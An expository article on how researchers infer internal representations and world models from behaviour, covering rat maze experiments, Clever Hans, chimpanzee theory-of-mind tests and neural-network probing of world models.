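# Inferring what an agent represents from how it behaves

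## What it means for an agent to model something

Animals, people and machines often act on things they cannot currently sense. A squirrel digs where it buried a nut last month, and a driver turns off early because of a traffic jam two miles ahead. Psychologists, and more recently artificial intelligence researchers, explain much of this behaviour by supposing that the agent has an internal representation, something inside it that stands in for the absent thing. An agent here is anything that senses and acts, from a bee to a trained neural network. Watching an animal does not reveal its representations directly, but researchers often have little besides its behaviour to go on. They therefore build behavioural tests in which an agent that has a given representation should behave differently from one that lacks it.

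The idea is older than the field of AI. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and use it to try out alternatives before acting. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, Craik's proposal influenced both cognitive psychology and early AI, but researchers still disagree about what such a model has to contain and how to detect one.

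### From hidden food to a definition

Suppose a squirrel sees a nut go under one of four identical flowerpots, spends ten minutes behind a screen, then comes back and tips over the right pot. The nut has no smell, and nobody in the room hints at which pot is right. Since nothing in the scene now marks the right pot, the squirrel must have some inner state that depends on where the nut went and so carries information about the nut.

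"Information" has an exact sense here. The philosopher Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, which measures how far knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the nut's location and R is the squirrel's inner state, then

I(X, R) = H(X) − H(X|R).

H(X), the entropy of X, measures how widely the probability spreads over the possible locations, and H(X|R) measures the spread that remains for someone who knows R. With four equally likely pots, H(X) is 2 bits. An inner state that always matches the right pot leaves no uncertainty, so it carries all 2 bits. One that matches seven times in ten and otherwise points to a wrong pot at random leaves about 1.36 bits of uncertainty and carries about 0.64. A state can therefore carry information about a thing and still often be wrong.

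A state must do more than carry information about something to represent it. An observer could learn as much about the squirrel's state from the nut's location as about the nut's location from the squirrel's state, yet nobody would say that the nut represents the squirrel. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but the tree does nothing with it. The squirrel's state differs because it guides the search. It also lasts while the nut is out of sight. Representation does not strictly require persistence, since a squirrel may well represent a nut it is looking at. But most of the tests depend on persistence, because while the nut is in view, the sight of it could steer the animal from moment to moment.

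Finally, the state can be wrong. If the experimenter moves the nut while the screen is up, the squirrel should go to the old pot and find nothing. That error would show that its record of the nut, rather than the nut itself, guides the squirrel's search. An internal representation, then, is an inner state that carries information about something outside the agent, guides what the agent does, and can be wrong.

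An old experiment on rats comes close to a real case of such an error. Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, describes how a researcher named Elliott trained one group of rats to run a maze for bran mash, which rats like very much, and another group to run it for sunflower seeds, which they like less. The mash group ran faster. On the tenth day Elliott switched the mash group to seeds. Once these rats discovered the change, they became slower than the rats that had received seeds all along. Both groups now ran for the same food, so the difference must come from the mash group's earlier experience. If their habit had merely weakened to suit a poorer reward, they would presumably have slowed only to the other group's speed. Edward Tolman, the psychologist who reported the experiment in 1932, took it as evidence that the rats expected mash. The experiment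 does not show what form the expectation took.

### A representation of the present and a world model

A world model represents how an environment changes, including how it responds to the agent's own actions. This requires more than representing the environment's current state. A squirrel can know which pot hides the nut without knowing what would happen if it pushed the pot off the ledge, so finding the right pot is not evidence that it has a world model. Craik had world models in mind, since trying out alternatives in the head requires some way of working out what each would lead to. An agent with a world model could in principle foresee the result of an action it has never taken.

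Writers on AI do not all define "model" the same way. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, a model normally covers both the state of the environment and the effects of actions on it. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) deliberately limit "world model" to a representation of the current state, leaving the effects of actions for later work. Their narrower definition is still useful because it gives a precise account of what it means for a system to represent a state of the world.

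They imagine a robot vacuum cleaner. The living room is the world W. A camera turns the room into data (call this step α), and the first part of a neural network (f₁) turns the data into a pattern of internal activity Z. A person could also describe the room much more simply, as a floor plan with the robot's position on it. Call the step from room to floor plan φ. The network contains this simplified picture if there is some function g which recovers it from the internal activity, so that

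φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

If the camera records the room and the network processes the image, the floor plan read off the network's activity is the same as the one taken directly from the room.

As it stands, this is too easy to satisfy, because with no limit on g one could pick any function and define φ to match it. Li and colleagues therefore require both to be simple, for instance linear in the case of g. For a world model to count as learned, they also require that no equally simple function can recover the same model from the raw data. In their example, counts of which words occur near which others already contain, in roughly linear form, a good deal of information about geography and social relations. Someone who finds the same facts inside a network trained on such counts has therefore learned little about what the network does. The squirrel example has a similar problem. If a scuff mark beside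 the right pot shows where the nut is, the squirrel could get that information from the scene, so finding it in the squirrel on arrival proves nothing about memory.

### Storing information and using it

An agent can also contain information that does not affect its behavior. Li and colleagues discuss a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its artificial neurons was an excellent predictor of whether the reviewer was pleased or displeased, but a later study raised doubts about whether the network relies on that neuron to predict text. Li and colleagues regard the results as unclear.

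Researchers who study animals usually face the opposite problem. When an animal's behaviour shows no sign of knowledge, they have to ask whether the animal lacks the knowledge or merely has no reason to use it. The classic experiments on this question concern latent learning, which does not show in behaviour until the animal has a use for it.

In 1929 H. C. Blodgett let hungry rats explore a maze whose food box was empty. On the seventh day they still entered as many blind alleys as on the first. Blodgett then put food in the box, and almost at once the rats made as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start.

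Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran a larger version in 1930, with three groups of rats in a difficult maze. One group found food at the end on every successful run, another never found any, and the third found it only from the eleventh day on. Each rat had one trial a day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, and the experiment lasted 17 days. Tolman and Honzik counted wrong turns.

Ormrod explains that if learning depends on reward, the rats that always found food should improve steadily, and the rats that never did should stay as bad as they began. The third group should make no progress for ten days and then start learning as fast as the first group did at the start. The always-fed rats did improve steadily. But the third group's errors dropped abruptly on day 12, the first run after they had found food, to the level of the rats that had been finding it since day 1. Afterwards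 they did slightly better than those rats. A single meal is very little training for a difficult maze, so the rats had probably been learning it during the first ten days, though their running hardly showed it. Tolman concluded that reward affects performance more than learning, by giving the animal a reason to act on what it knows.

On day 10, an observer comparing the first and third groups would have wrongly concluded that only the first knew the maze. Poor performance is weak evidence that an animal lacks a representation unless the tester has some reason to believe the animal wanted what the task offered.

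It is easy to claim too much for these experiments, though. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004 and found several errors that persisted. One was the statement that the experiments show unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. The data themselves give some reason for caution. The rats that never found food also got better at the maze, though Macmillan's *Latent Learning* puts the gain over 17 days at "not by much", so something other than food may have been rewarding them. Getting out of the maze at the end of a run is one candidate. Jensen also objects to the textbook claims that behavioural theories could not account for the results and that a cognitive map is the only explanation left. A cognitive map is a stored layout of places from which an animal can work out routes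 it has never taken, and nothing in the 1930 design called for a new route. The rats could have learned which corner follows which, and which turns lead nowhere, without any overall layout. (Tolman's better-known evidence for maps was a maze shortcut, and a meta-analysis by Duvelle and Grieves, in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reports that the result replicates poorly.)

Tolman may not have meant to explain behaviour by inner representations, although philosophers and psychologists usually credit his paper "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" with an early explanation of that kind. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reading interprets the text through later psychology and badly distorts it. Another reading is possible, because "this rat expects food at the end" can be defined as a tendency to run there when hungry. The phrase then describes the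 rat's behaviour and leaves open what produces it.

### Why behaviour leaves the mechanism open

Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so observers cannot tell from behaviour alone which mechanism an agent has. Philosophers describe this by saying that behaviour underdetermines mechanism. A mechanism that would produce the same behaviour without the claimed representation is a rival explanation, and much of the work in designing a test is finding such rivals beforehand.

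*Place vs. Response Learning*, a history of maze research, reproduces a clear example from Tolman and his colleagues. A rat learns to find food that always lies at the same end of a maze. Training may have disposed it to follow paths with a certain look, such as a particular pattern of knotholes in the wood. It may have disposed it to turn right at the junction. Or the rat may head for the place where the food is, say under the window and to the left of the radiator. All of these bring the rat to the food on every trial, so more trials of the same kind would not tell them apart. Tolman's group set the knotholes aside because Honzik had found that rats had trouble steering by cues inside a maze. Starting the rat from the opposite side separates the other two, because a habit of turning right then takes it away from the food, while a rat that heads for the place turns left. Even then, the rat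 that turns left may only be running towards a window it can see.

The standard rival explanation in Tolman's day was the learned association. Stimulus-response theories, which dominated psychology in the first half of the twentieth century, held that experience strengthens connections between what an animal senses and what it does. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* reports that these connections were often compared to a telephone switchboard, which couples incoming signals to outgoing ones. A long enough chain of them can take a rat through a maze, with each corner triggering the next turn, even if the rat has no record of where the food is.

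The extreme case is a lookup table, a list that pairs every possible situation with a response. Li and colleagues point out that one could easily write a program that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the moves so far. The game has fewer than a million possible move sequences, counting unfinished games, so the table would fit on an ordinary computer. Li and colleagues still think it unhelpful to say that a program that predicts this way has a model of the game.

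The program does not represent the board because it has no single state that corresponds to a position. It does keep the sequence of moves, which determines the board, so in the sense of mutual information it contains full information about the position. But two orders of play that lead to the same board lead to different entries in the table, and corrupting one entry would leave the other intact. A program that worked from a representation of the board would go wrong in both cases or in neither. The two programs behave identically as long as everything works, and would differ only in their errors.

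The argument extends to any agent. AI researchers use the word "policy" for the rule that determines an agent's next action from its situation, history and goal. Any policy observed over a finite number of trials could logically be a table, but in practice the table would be implausibly large. If an agent receives one of two signals at each step, ten steps allow 1,024 different histories and fifty steps allow about a quadrillion. Training, evolution or a programmer would also have to supply each entry, so an agent that does well in situations for which it cannot have acquired entries is probably not using a table. Success on new cases is therefore much stronger evidence against a table than further success on old ones.

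There is a large middle ground of partial rules between a pure table and a full model, and behaviour misleads most easily there. Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan. Quanta Magazine reports that its performance collapsed when they blocked a random 1% of the streets. A system with a consistent street map should have found its way round the closures, but on ordinary trips it would have looked much the same as the language model.

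### What philosophers require of a representation

The philosopher William Ramsey argues that an inner state should be called a representation only if it plays a distinctively representational role. In Yetman's account of his argument, people who work with neural networks now apply the word to practically anything that comes causally between input and output, and a theory of mind built on that usage amounts only to the claim that some inner states affect others. The spring in a mousetrap comes between the mouse's step and the snap of the bar, but saying that the spring stands for the mouse adds nothing to the explanation of how the trap works.

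Yetman tries to meet the demand with four conditions. A system represents a feature if an inner state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour towards the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman holds that the four conditions are jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether each is necessary. He illustrates them with a paper map of Toronto. Someone who can only use the map to mop up milk cannot exploit its information about the streets. The map also carries information about the printer's ink stock, but it does not represent the stock because nobody navigates by that information.

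The important word for testing is "robust", which means that the behaviour would survive small changes in the surrounding conditions, including changes that never happen. Yetman borrows an example from Nicholas Shea, whose 2018 account ties representation to information that a system exploits to carry out a task. A squirrel gets to a bird feeder under many different conditions. We can explain all these successes together by supposing that it represents the feeder's position and has the goal of reaching it, whereas a description of nerves and muscles would differ from one set of conditions to the next. Shea considers two relations especially useful to a system: a correlation with a causal basis, such as that between smoke and fire, and a correspondence of structure, such as that between a map and a city. The flowerpot squirrel needs only a correlation, with one state for each pot, but working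 out a new route seems to require a correspondence of structure.

Shea holds that correct representation explains why behaviour succeeds and incorrect representation explains why it fails. Yetman thinks this ties representation too closely to success, because the outcome also depends on how the system uses the representation. Someone who holds the Toronto map upside down will get lost every time, but it would be odd to conclude that he has no map. If Yetman is right, and the example is persuasive, a consistent pattern of error can be evidence for a representation, and a tester who records only whether answers are right or wrong may miss that evidence.

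### Intelligent behaviour without representations

The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further than any of these critics and questioned whether intelligent behaviour needs representations at all. He had given up on world models by the late 1980s, and in 1991 he argued in print that "the world is its own best model" and that explicit representations get in the way. A stored copy of the surroundings takes effort to build and goes out of date, while an agent with working sensors can look again. A robot can follow a wall without storing the wall's shape, by turning towards it when the distance grows and away from it when the distance shrinks. Yetman accepts that organisms manage some tasks in this way, through reflexes or continuous feedback between perception and action.

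In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved a well-known theorem, which they took to show that the simplest good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If that held generally, competent control would prove that an agent has a model, and nobody would need special tests. Li and colleagues doubt that the theorem applies to neural networks, because its proof relies on premises that real settings are very unlikely to meet.

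Brooks's argument seems strongest where the agent can sense what it needs at the moment it acts. It is much weaker for the squirrel and the flowerpots, where looking again shows only four identical pots and no nut. An agent that still chooses correctly must have retained some information about where the nut is, or that information must still be available in its surroundings, such as in a scent, a scuff mark or the direction in which somebody in the room is looking.

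## Stating the claim and the rival explanations before the test

"The squirrel knows where the nut is" is hard to prove wrong. Someone could say that the squirrel knew if it tips over the right pot, knew roughly if it tips over the neighbouring pot, and knew but was not hungry if it sits in a corner. To make the claim testable, a researcher has to say beforehand what the squirrel has retained and how it should therefore act. The researcher also has to spell out the rival explanations beforehand, since a vague rival can be made to fit any result too.

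### From "it knows" to a claim that can fail

The claim has to specify what the inner state is about, how detailed it is, how long it lasts and which actions it can guide. The squirrel may have retained which pot hides the nut, or only which way it was facing when the nut disappeared, and these would lead it to different pots if it came back in from the other side of the room. It may also have retained what kind of food is there, as Elliott's rats seem to have done with their bran mash. A squirrel that usually errs by one pot has a rough record of the place, so a claim that it remembers the exact pot would be too strong. Success after ten minutes behind a screen is no evidence that it remembers nuts buried last month. And a record that guides digging may not guide other actions, such as chasing off another squirrel that approaches the right pot.

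A testable version might be that, after seeing a nut go under one of four identical pots, the squirrel remembers for ten minutes which pot it was and can use that memory to search from a side of the room it has never started from. Each part could be false on its own.

Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, narrowed a much harder claim in the same way. They took "know" to mean only what a conspecific (here, another chimpanzee) had or had not seen in the immediate past. They did not claim that chimpanzees can work out how a scene looks from someone else's angle. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* makes a related argument about choosing the right benchmark. Psychologists often test for an understanding of other minds by asking whether the subject can attribute a false belief. The paper treats this as a poor way to find out whether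 an animal attributes seeing, since belief is a more advanced state. An animal could fail a false-belief test and still represent what others see.

### The usual rivals

People can give an answer away without knowing it. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse named Clever Hans became famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. Some of the foremost experts on animal behaviour at first accepted the skill as real (Beran, 2012, *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*). The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried questions to which nobody present knew the answer. Hans's owner, von Osten, whispered one number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add them. Hans got 3 out of 31 right, according to a passage from Pfungst quoted in Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020).

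In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst also reports testing the horse in large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, and in only 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners were signaling to Hans without realizing it. They bent forward very slightly after posing a problem, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, and he stopped. Once Pfungst knew the movements, he could make Hans tap any number he liked.

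An earlier round of the same experiment nearly led to the opposite conclusion. Von Osten had supplied smaller blinders, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had managed to see round them. Hans was right in 72% of those tests, compared with 24% of the 25 tests in which he clearly could not see the questioner. Von Osten counted both groups as tests without sight, which gave Hans a score of about 53%. That looks like good evidence that he did not need to see the questioner.

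Beran wrote his article because he kept reviewing animal studies in which one person set up the choice, watched the animal choose and wrote down the result. He gives no weight to assurances that the experimenter looked straight ahead, because people cannot monitor movements they do not know they are making. He recommends splitting the job so that whoever watches the response does not know which response is correct. In *Vocal usage learning and vocal comprehension learning in harbor seals*, the experimenter heard white noise through headphones while the seal heard a sound, and learned which sound it was only after the seal answered. Beran also cites a study of detection dogs by Lit and colleagues, in which handlers who wrongly believed that a spot held a target scent reported more alerts there. He takes this to mean that the handlers' beliefs changed what the dogs did, but the handlers reported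 the alerts themselves, so some of the effect may have been in how they judged the dogs' behaviour.

Even without cues from people, an animal can learn the right answer from the test's rewards. In 1990 Povinelli and colleagues let chimpanzees choose whether to beg from a person who had watched someone hide food or from one who had not. The chimpanzees came to prefer the one who had watched, but Hare and colleagues point out that they needed scores of trials, each followed by feedback. A chimpanzee with no idea what the two people knew would behave the same way if it gradually learned which person led it to food. If no choice is rewarded during the test trials, the animal cannot learn the answer from them.

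An animal that follows a rule about something visible can also seem to understand more than it does. Povinelli and Eddy found in 1996 that chimpanzees begged from a person facing them rather than from one whose back was turned, as if they understood who could see them. But when one of the two people had a bucket over his head, the chimpanzees begged from either. A rule such as "beg from whoever faces me" explains both results.

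Natural selection may have built in some rules, so animals would not need to learn them. A chimpanzee might inherit a tendency to avoid food that a dominant animal has faced, without any notion of what the dominant saw. This creates a trade-off in test design. Animals often do best in situations like those their ancestors faced, but Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argue in *Chimpanzee minds* that evolution is also most likely to have supplied a special-purpose response for those situations.

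Finally, the information may still be available to the agent in the room, most obviously through the smell of food. The arctic fox's apparatus in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* had scent containers inside, presumably so that smell would not reveal which compartment held the food.

### Making the explanations disagree

In a useful test, the claim and its rivals predict different behavior from the animal. One trial with four flowerpots can distinguish several explanations. Suppose the squirrel has always found food under pot 1. Today it watches a nut go under pot 2. While the screen is up, the experimenter moves the nut to pot 3 and leaves, and a colleague who wrongly believes the nut is under pot 4 takes over. A squirrel that follows its reward history should go to pot 1, one that smells the nut to pot 3, and one that reads the colleague to pot 4. Only a squirrel that remembers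 what it saw has a reason to choose pot 2.

The squirrel might still have kept its body turned towards pot 2 the whole time, so the experimenter should bring it back in from the other side. An inherited tendency to dig where food last vanished would also take it to pot 2. But the squirrel could not act on that tendency without a record of where the food vanished, so this explanation does not compete with the claim that it has such a record.

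How much a result supports the claim depends on how much more probable the claim makes it than the rival does:

strength of evidence = P(result | claim) / P(result | rival).

Suppose a squirrel that remembers where the nut is chooses pot 2 eight times in ten, and one that doesn't remember chooses at random and so picks it one time in four. A single correct choice favours memory by 0.8/0.25, or 3.2 to 1. If five squirrels all choose pot 2 on their first such trial, the ratio is 3.2⁵, or about 336 to 1. Now suppose a squirrel has had a hundred rewarded trials with the nut always under the same pot, and scores 90%. A memory of where it saw the nut go and a learned habit of visiting that pot both predict about 90%, so the ratio is close to 1, and another hundred trials would not improve it. Success on the first trial of a new situation is therefore stronger evidence of memory than a high score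 after training, because the animal has not yet had any reward from which to learn the answer.

The new situation has to be one in which the rival explanations predict different results. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes such a design by Zentall and Hogan. Some pigeons learned to pick whichever shape, a circle or a plus sign, matched a sample, and others learned to pick the one that did not match. The shapes were then replaced with red and green, and half the birds kept the relation they had learned while the other half had to switch to the opposite one. If the birds had learned only what to do with circles and pluses, both halves should do equally well at first on the colours. If they had learned "same" or "different", the birds that kept their relation should do better at first.

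An animal's history matters too, because a problem that looks new to the experimenter may be made up of parts the animal already knows. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had seen chimpanzees reach bananas by what looked like sudden insight. B. F. Skinner and Robert Epstein set out to simulate this with pigeons. *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* describes how they trained the birds in a series of phases before presenting a situation the birds had never met. Someone who saw only the last stage could easily credit the pigeons with more than they had learned in training.

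### Do chimpanzees represent what others have seen?

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the phrase "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, and asked whether chimpanzees have it. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah four videotapes of a man trying to reach bananas, and after each one offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. The trainer left the room while she chose. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem in which the man had to unload heavy blocks from a box.

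Premack and Woodruff considered rival explanations. Sarah could not have been matching objects in the photograph to objects in the film, because every object appeared in every scene. But she might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked its next step, or chosen what she would have done in the man's place. They admitted that the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. One problem in a later set showed a man locked in a cage, and the correct photograph showed a key. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* points out that Sarah may simply have associated keys with doors.

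Hare and colleagues wanted a more natural situation, so they had chimpanzees compete for food. A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee waited in cages on either side of a middle cage, where two cloth bags served as barriers. An experimenter put a piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one of the bags, always in the subordinate's sight. Sometimes the dominant's door was ajar and the dominant could watch. In the "uninformed" condition, the door stayed shut. In the "misinformed" condition, the dominant saw the fruit go behind one bag, then the door closed and the experimenter moved the fruit behind the other. In a control for this condition, the dominant also saw the move.

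The subordinate then got a head start. The dominant's door stayed closed until the subordinate's hand touched the floor of the middle cage, or for 30 seconds if she did not come in, so the subordinate chose before she could react to anything the dominant did. In every condition she saw fruit on her side of a bag and a closed door opposite, and the conditions differed only in what she had witnessed earlier.

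Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairings with dominants, and each pairing had four trials per condition. Eight of the nine got more of the food when the dominant had not seen the hiding than when it had, and the ninth did equally well in both conditions. The comparison between the misinformed condition and its control came out the same way. If what the dominant had seen made no difference, all eight animals that did better in one condition would differ in the predicted direction in about one in 256 experiments. Performance did not change detectably over the four sessions, which is evidence against learning during the test, though a modest improvement could go unnoticed with nine animals.

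The misinformed condition also addresses a rival explanation that Hare and colleagues call the intimidation hypothesis. A dominant that watches food being hidden may look threatening, and the subordinate may simply stay frightened. But the dominant watched food being hidden in both the misinformed condition and its control, so it had the same chance to look threatening in each. Subordinates still got more food when the dominant had not seen the food being moved.

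In a second experiment, eight subordinates saw a dominant watch food being hidden. During a 90-second delay, the experimenters either left that dominant in place or replaced it with another that had not seen the hiding. Seven subordinates got more food when competing against the replacement, and one did equally well against both. According to Hare and colleagues, the pattern appeared immediately, and two of the eight had not taken part in the first experiment.

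A third experiment failed. It used two pieces of fruit, and the dominant had seen the experimenter hide only one of them. The subordinates showed no reliable preference for the other piece. Hare and colleagues noticed that dominants had started following the subordinate to whichever bag she approached, which they did on 34% of trials. When a dominant does this, what it has seen hardly matters. They concluded that the set-up was not a valid test. Their explanation is reasonable and supported by data, but they arrived at it after the prediction had failed, and they list a lack of the ability among the possible reasons. The failure should count somewhat against the two successes.

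Povinelli and Vonk accept the results but dispute what they mean. They argue that a chimpanzee could succeed in the first experiment by avoiding food if that dominant was present and facing the food when it was put in its current place. Replacing one dominant with another does not rule this out, because the subordinate can keep track of who was present. They suppose that chimpanzees form abstract categories of behaviour, predict what follows from them and adjust their own actions, which is more than a crude chain of stimulus and response. A subordinate that works this way has an internal representation of who faced what. The disagreement is about the content of that representation, particularly whether it includes the fact that the other animal saw the food.

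Their strongest point is that more controls of the same kind cannot help. To infer that a rival has seen the food, a chimpanzee must first notice something about the rival's behaviour, such as where it was facing. Whatever the chimpanzee then predicts from "she saw it", it could have predicted from "she was facing it". They instead propose a test adapted from a suggestion by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee first puts on two buckets, a red one that leaves it in darkness and a blue one that it can see through. It then chooses whether to beg from a person wearing the red bucket or from one wearing the blue. Because it has never seen how anybody behaves in either bucket, it cannot use a rule about others' behaviour and has only its own experience to guide the choice.

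*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) reports a version of this test with chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. It built on the method of *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016), which found that apes watching a film look towards the place where an actor falsely believes an object to be. In the 2019 study, 47 apes first spent about five minutes with a white cloth barrier and had a short reminder before the test. The barrier was opaque for 23 of them, while the other 24 had one that was translucent up close but looked identical to the opaque one from a distance.

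All the apes then watched the same film. An ape-like character hides an object in one of two boxes while a man looks on. The man goes behind the barrier, and the character moves the object to the other box, then takes it away altogether. The man comes back and reaches towards a point midway between the boxes for six seconds, while an eye tracker records where the ape looks. If T is the time it spends looking at the box where the man last saw the object and D the time on the other box, its score is

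(T − D) / (T + D),

which is above zero when the ape favours the first box. An ape that knows the barrier as opaque should expect the man to search there. One that knows it as translucent has no reason to, since the man could have watched the object leave.

Apes in the opaque group did favour that box (P = 0.019), apes in the see-through group showed no preference, and the two groups differed (P = 0.033). But 17 of the 47 apes looked at neither box, so they had no score, and a second measure, which box an ape looked at first, showed no difference between the groups. The evidence is therefore modest, though it helps that Kano and colleagues checked whether one group had paid more attention to the film and found that both had watched the barrier and the moving object about equally.

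Other tests of this type have given mixed results. Eighteen-month-old children behaved like the apes after trying on an opaque or a trick blindfold. Chimpanzees in earlier studies did not favour a person in a see-through visor when begging, though they did use their own experience of a screen when stealing food from a competitor. Dogs failed the test in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*.

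The original rule, that people search where they last saw a thing, cannot easily explain why apes watching identical films expected different things. Kano and colleagues concede that a revised rule could. An ape might learn whether the barrier blocks a line of sight, then expect people to search the last place to which they had a clear line. The ape would then be treating "seeing" as a matter of geometry, without attributing any inner experience. Even so, it would have to apply what it had learned about the barrier from its own position to someone else's, which requires much more than noticing which way a rival faces.

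### Morgan's canon

Morgan's canon, an old rule of comparative psychology (the study of behaviour across species), underlies this dispute. In the 1890s C. Lloyd Morgan, one of the field's founders, warned against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. He worried that observers would read human thoughts into animals on weak evidence, as many did with Hans a decade later.

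The canon has no agreed scale of higher and lower. A rule that tracks which individual was facing which piece of food, and updates when the food moves, is not obviously lower than a simple notion of seeing. The canon also does not stop an observer from crediting an animal with too little, as could easily have happened with Tolman and Honzik's unfed rats. Critics also complain that it does not challenge flattering assumptions about people. Humans solve many everyday problems with rules of thumb, so an animal that does the same has not necessarily fallen short of human performance.

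Appeals to simplicity have a similar problem. Those who credit chimpanzees with a theory of mind say that a single ability is simpler than a long list of separate rules, and that humans and chimpanzees probably think alike because they are closely related. Povinelli and Vonk reply that a chimpanzee with a theory of mind would need the behavioural categories anyway, so the proposal adds a second mechanism. Against the argument from kinship, they note that some bats echolocate while their closest living relatives do not. Their first reply works as long as one set of behavioural categories covers all the results. It gets weaker each time somebody has to revise the rule after an experiment, as happened with the line of sight.

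Morgan's canon is good advice for designing experiments because it prompts researchers to consider the lower-level explanation while they can still build a test against it. It is much less useful for choosing between explanations after the results are in, because the lower-level explanation may be false.

### Looking at errors as well as successes

Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, trace many stalemates between rival explanations to "success-testing", in which researchers check only whether an animal solves a problem. Success rarely shows which mechanism the animal used, because several can usually solve the same problem. Taylor and colleagues instead recommend "signature-testing", in which researchers look for the errors, biases and limits that a particular mechanism should produce.

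Clever Hans's mistakes illustrate this. Von Osten believed that Hans heard his inner speech, and he ran 20 tests in which he had supposedly blocked the sound. Hans got 19 wrong, each time by tapping too many times. A horse that miscounted would presumably stop too early about as often as too late, but a horse waiting for a stop signal from a man who expected him to fail would keep tapping.

Patterns of error can also rule out cueing when the experimenter was in view. The baboons in *Inherently Analog Quantity Representations in Olive Baboons (Papio anubis)* chose between two cups of food, and their accuracy depended on the ratio between the amounts. The experimenters knew how many pieces each cup held, so if the baboons had been following their unconscious cues, they should have been equally accurate at every ratio. The pattern does not show that the baboons were tracking number, because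 comparing the total amount of food could produce it too.

*How Insightful Is ‘Insight’?* applies the approach to New Caledonian crows, which drop stones down a tube to collapse a platform and release food. A crow that understood why the platform gives way should presumably prefer heavy objects to light ones, but the crows paid no attention to weight. Several explanations remain. One is that the crow pushes an object into the tube to extend its reach, finds the object too short and lets go.

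An animal's failure is informative only if the animal can handle the rest of the task. In *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* (2025), six chimpanzees performed at chance when a virtual competitor's preferences mattered, but they also performed at chance in the control condition. Their failure is therefore not evidence of a specific difficulty with preferences.

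A candidate signature already exists for apes and false beliefs. The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill have proposed that humans have, from infancy, a fast and limited system that records where another agent last encountered an object. An ape with a system like this would pass tests in which an object changes place, but should fail tests in which the actor is wrong about what the object is, for instance when he mistakes one object with two differently coloured sides for two objects. Kano and colleagues had not run the second kind of test when they published, but they name it as the way to find out whether apes represent beliefs or something simpler.

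## Testing memory for hidden objects

An animal that watches a nut being hidden under a flowerpot and picks the right pot after a delay may only have remembered the place for a few seconds, or simply stayed facing the pot. Over the past century, psychologists have designed harder versions of the task. The animal may have to remember which food went under the pot, follow the food when the pot moves, or take account of how long the food has been there.

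### Delayed choice among containers

The basic procedure goes back to Walter Hunter's *The Delayed Reaction in Animals and Children* (1913). Hunter taught animals to leave a box by whichever of three exits had a light above it, then began switching the light off before he released them. His rats and dogs could still choose correctly after the delay, but mostly when they had kept their heads or bodies pointed at the exit. Raccoons and children could choose correctly even after turning away.

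*Comparative behavior of primates. I. Delayed reaction tests on primates* reports tests on two apes, 21 monkeys and a lemur in zoo cages, with delays from zero to more than three minutes. Performance improved from the lemur and the South American monkeys up to the apes, although one lemur and two apes are too few to rank species by. Harlow (1932) then added distraction and disorientation during the delay, and concluded that the animals were not relying on gross body position. Some of the Old World monkeys also solved two delayed problems at once, which would be hard to do just by keeping the body pointed at the hidden objects.

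Beran and Minahan (2000), in *Monitoring Spatial Transpositions by Bonobos (Pan paniscus) and Chimpanzees (P. troglodytes)*, tested three chimpanzees and two bonobos, including Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with lexigrams, abstract symbols on a keyboard. An experimenter put a hand holding a sweet under each of four upside-down cups in turn, left the sweet under one while the ape watched, and pushed the tray forward. Four of the five apes made no mistakes in 20 or 25 trials, where guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. But the wait was under two seconds, so these scores are almost no evidence of how long apes remember. Tomonaga and Kaneko (2014), in *What did you choose just now?*, cite the case of a symbol-trained chimpanzee that remembered for 16 hours where an object lay in an outdoor enclosure.

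The test works only if the animal can tell where the food is solely from having watched it go under a cup. Smell is the most obvious problem. Rubbing the food on every cup helps, as does removing the hidden food just before the animal chooses. Food can also make a noise as it lands, so the experimenter should make the same noise at every cup. The animal may also not know whether food from an earlier trial is still there, so in *Delayed response task performance as a function of age in cynomolgus monkeys*, the experimenter began each trial by laying the cups on their sides to show the monkey that they were empty.

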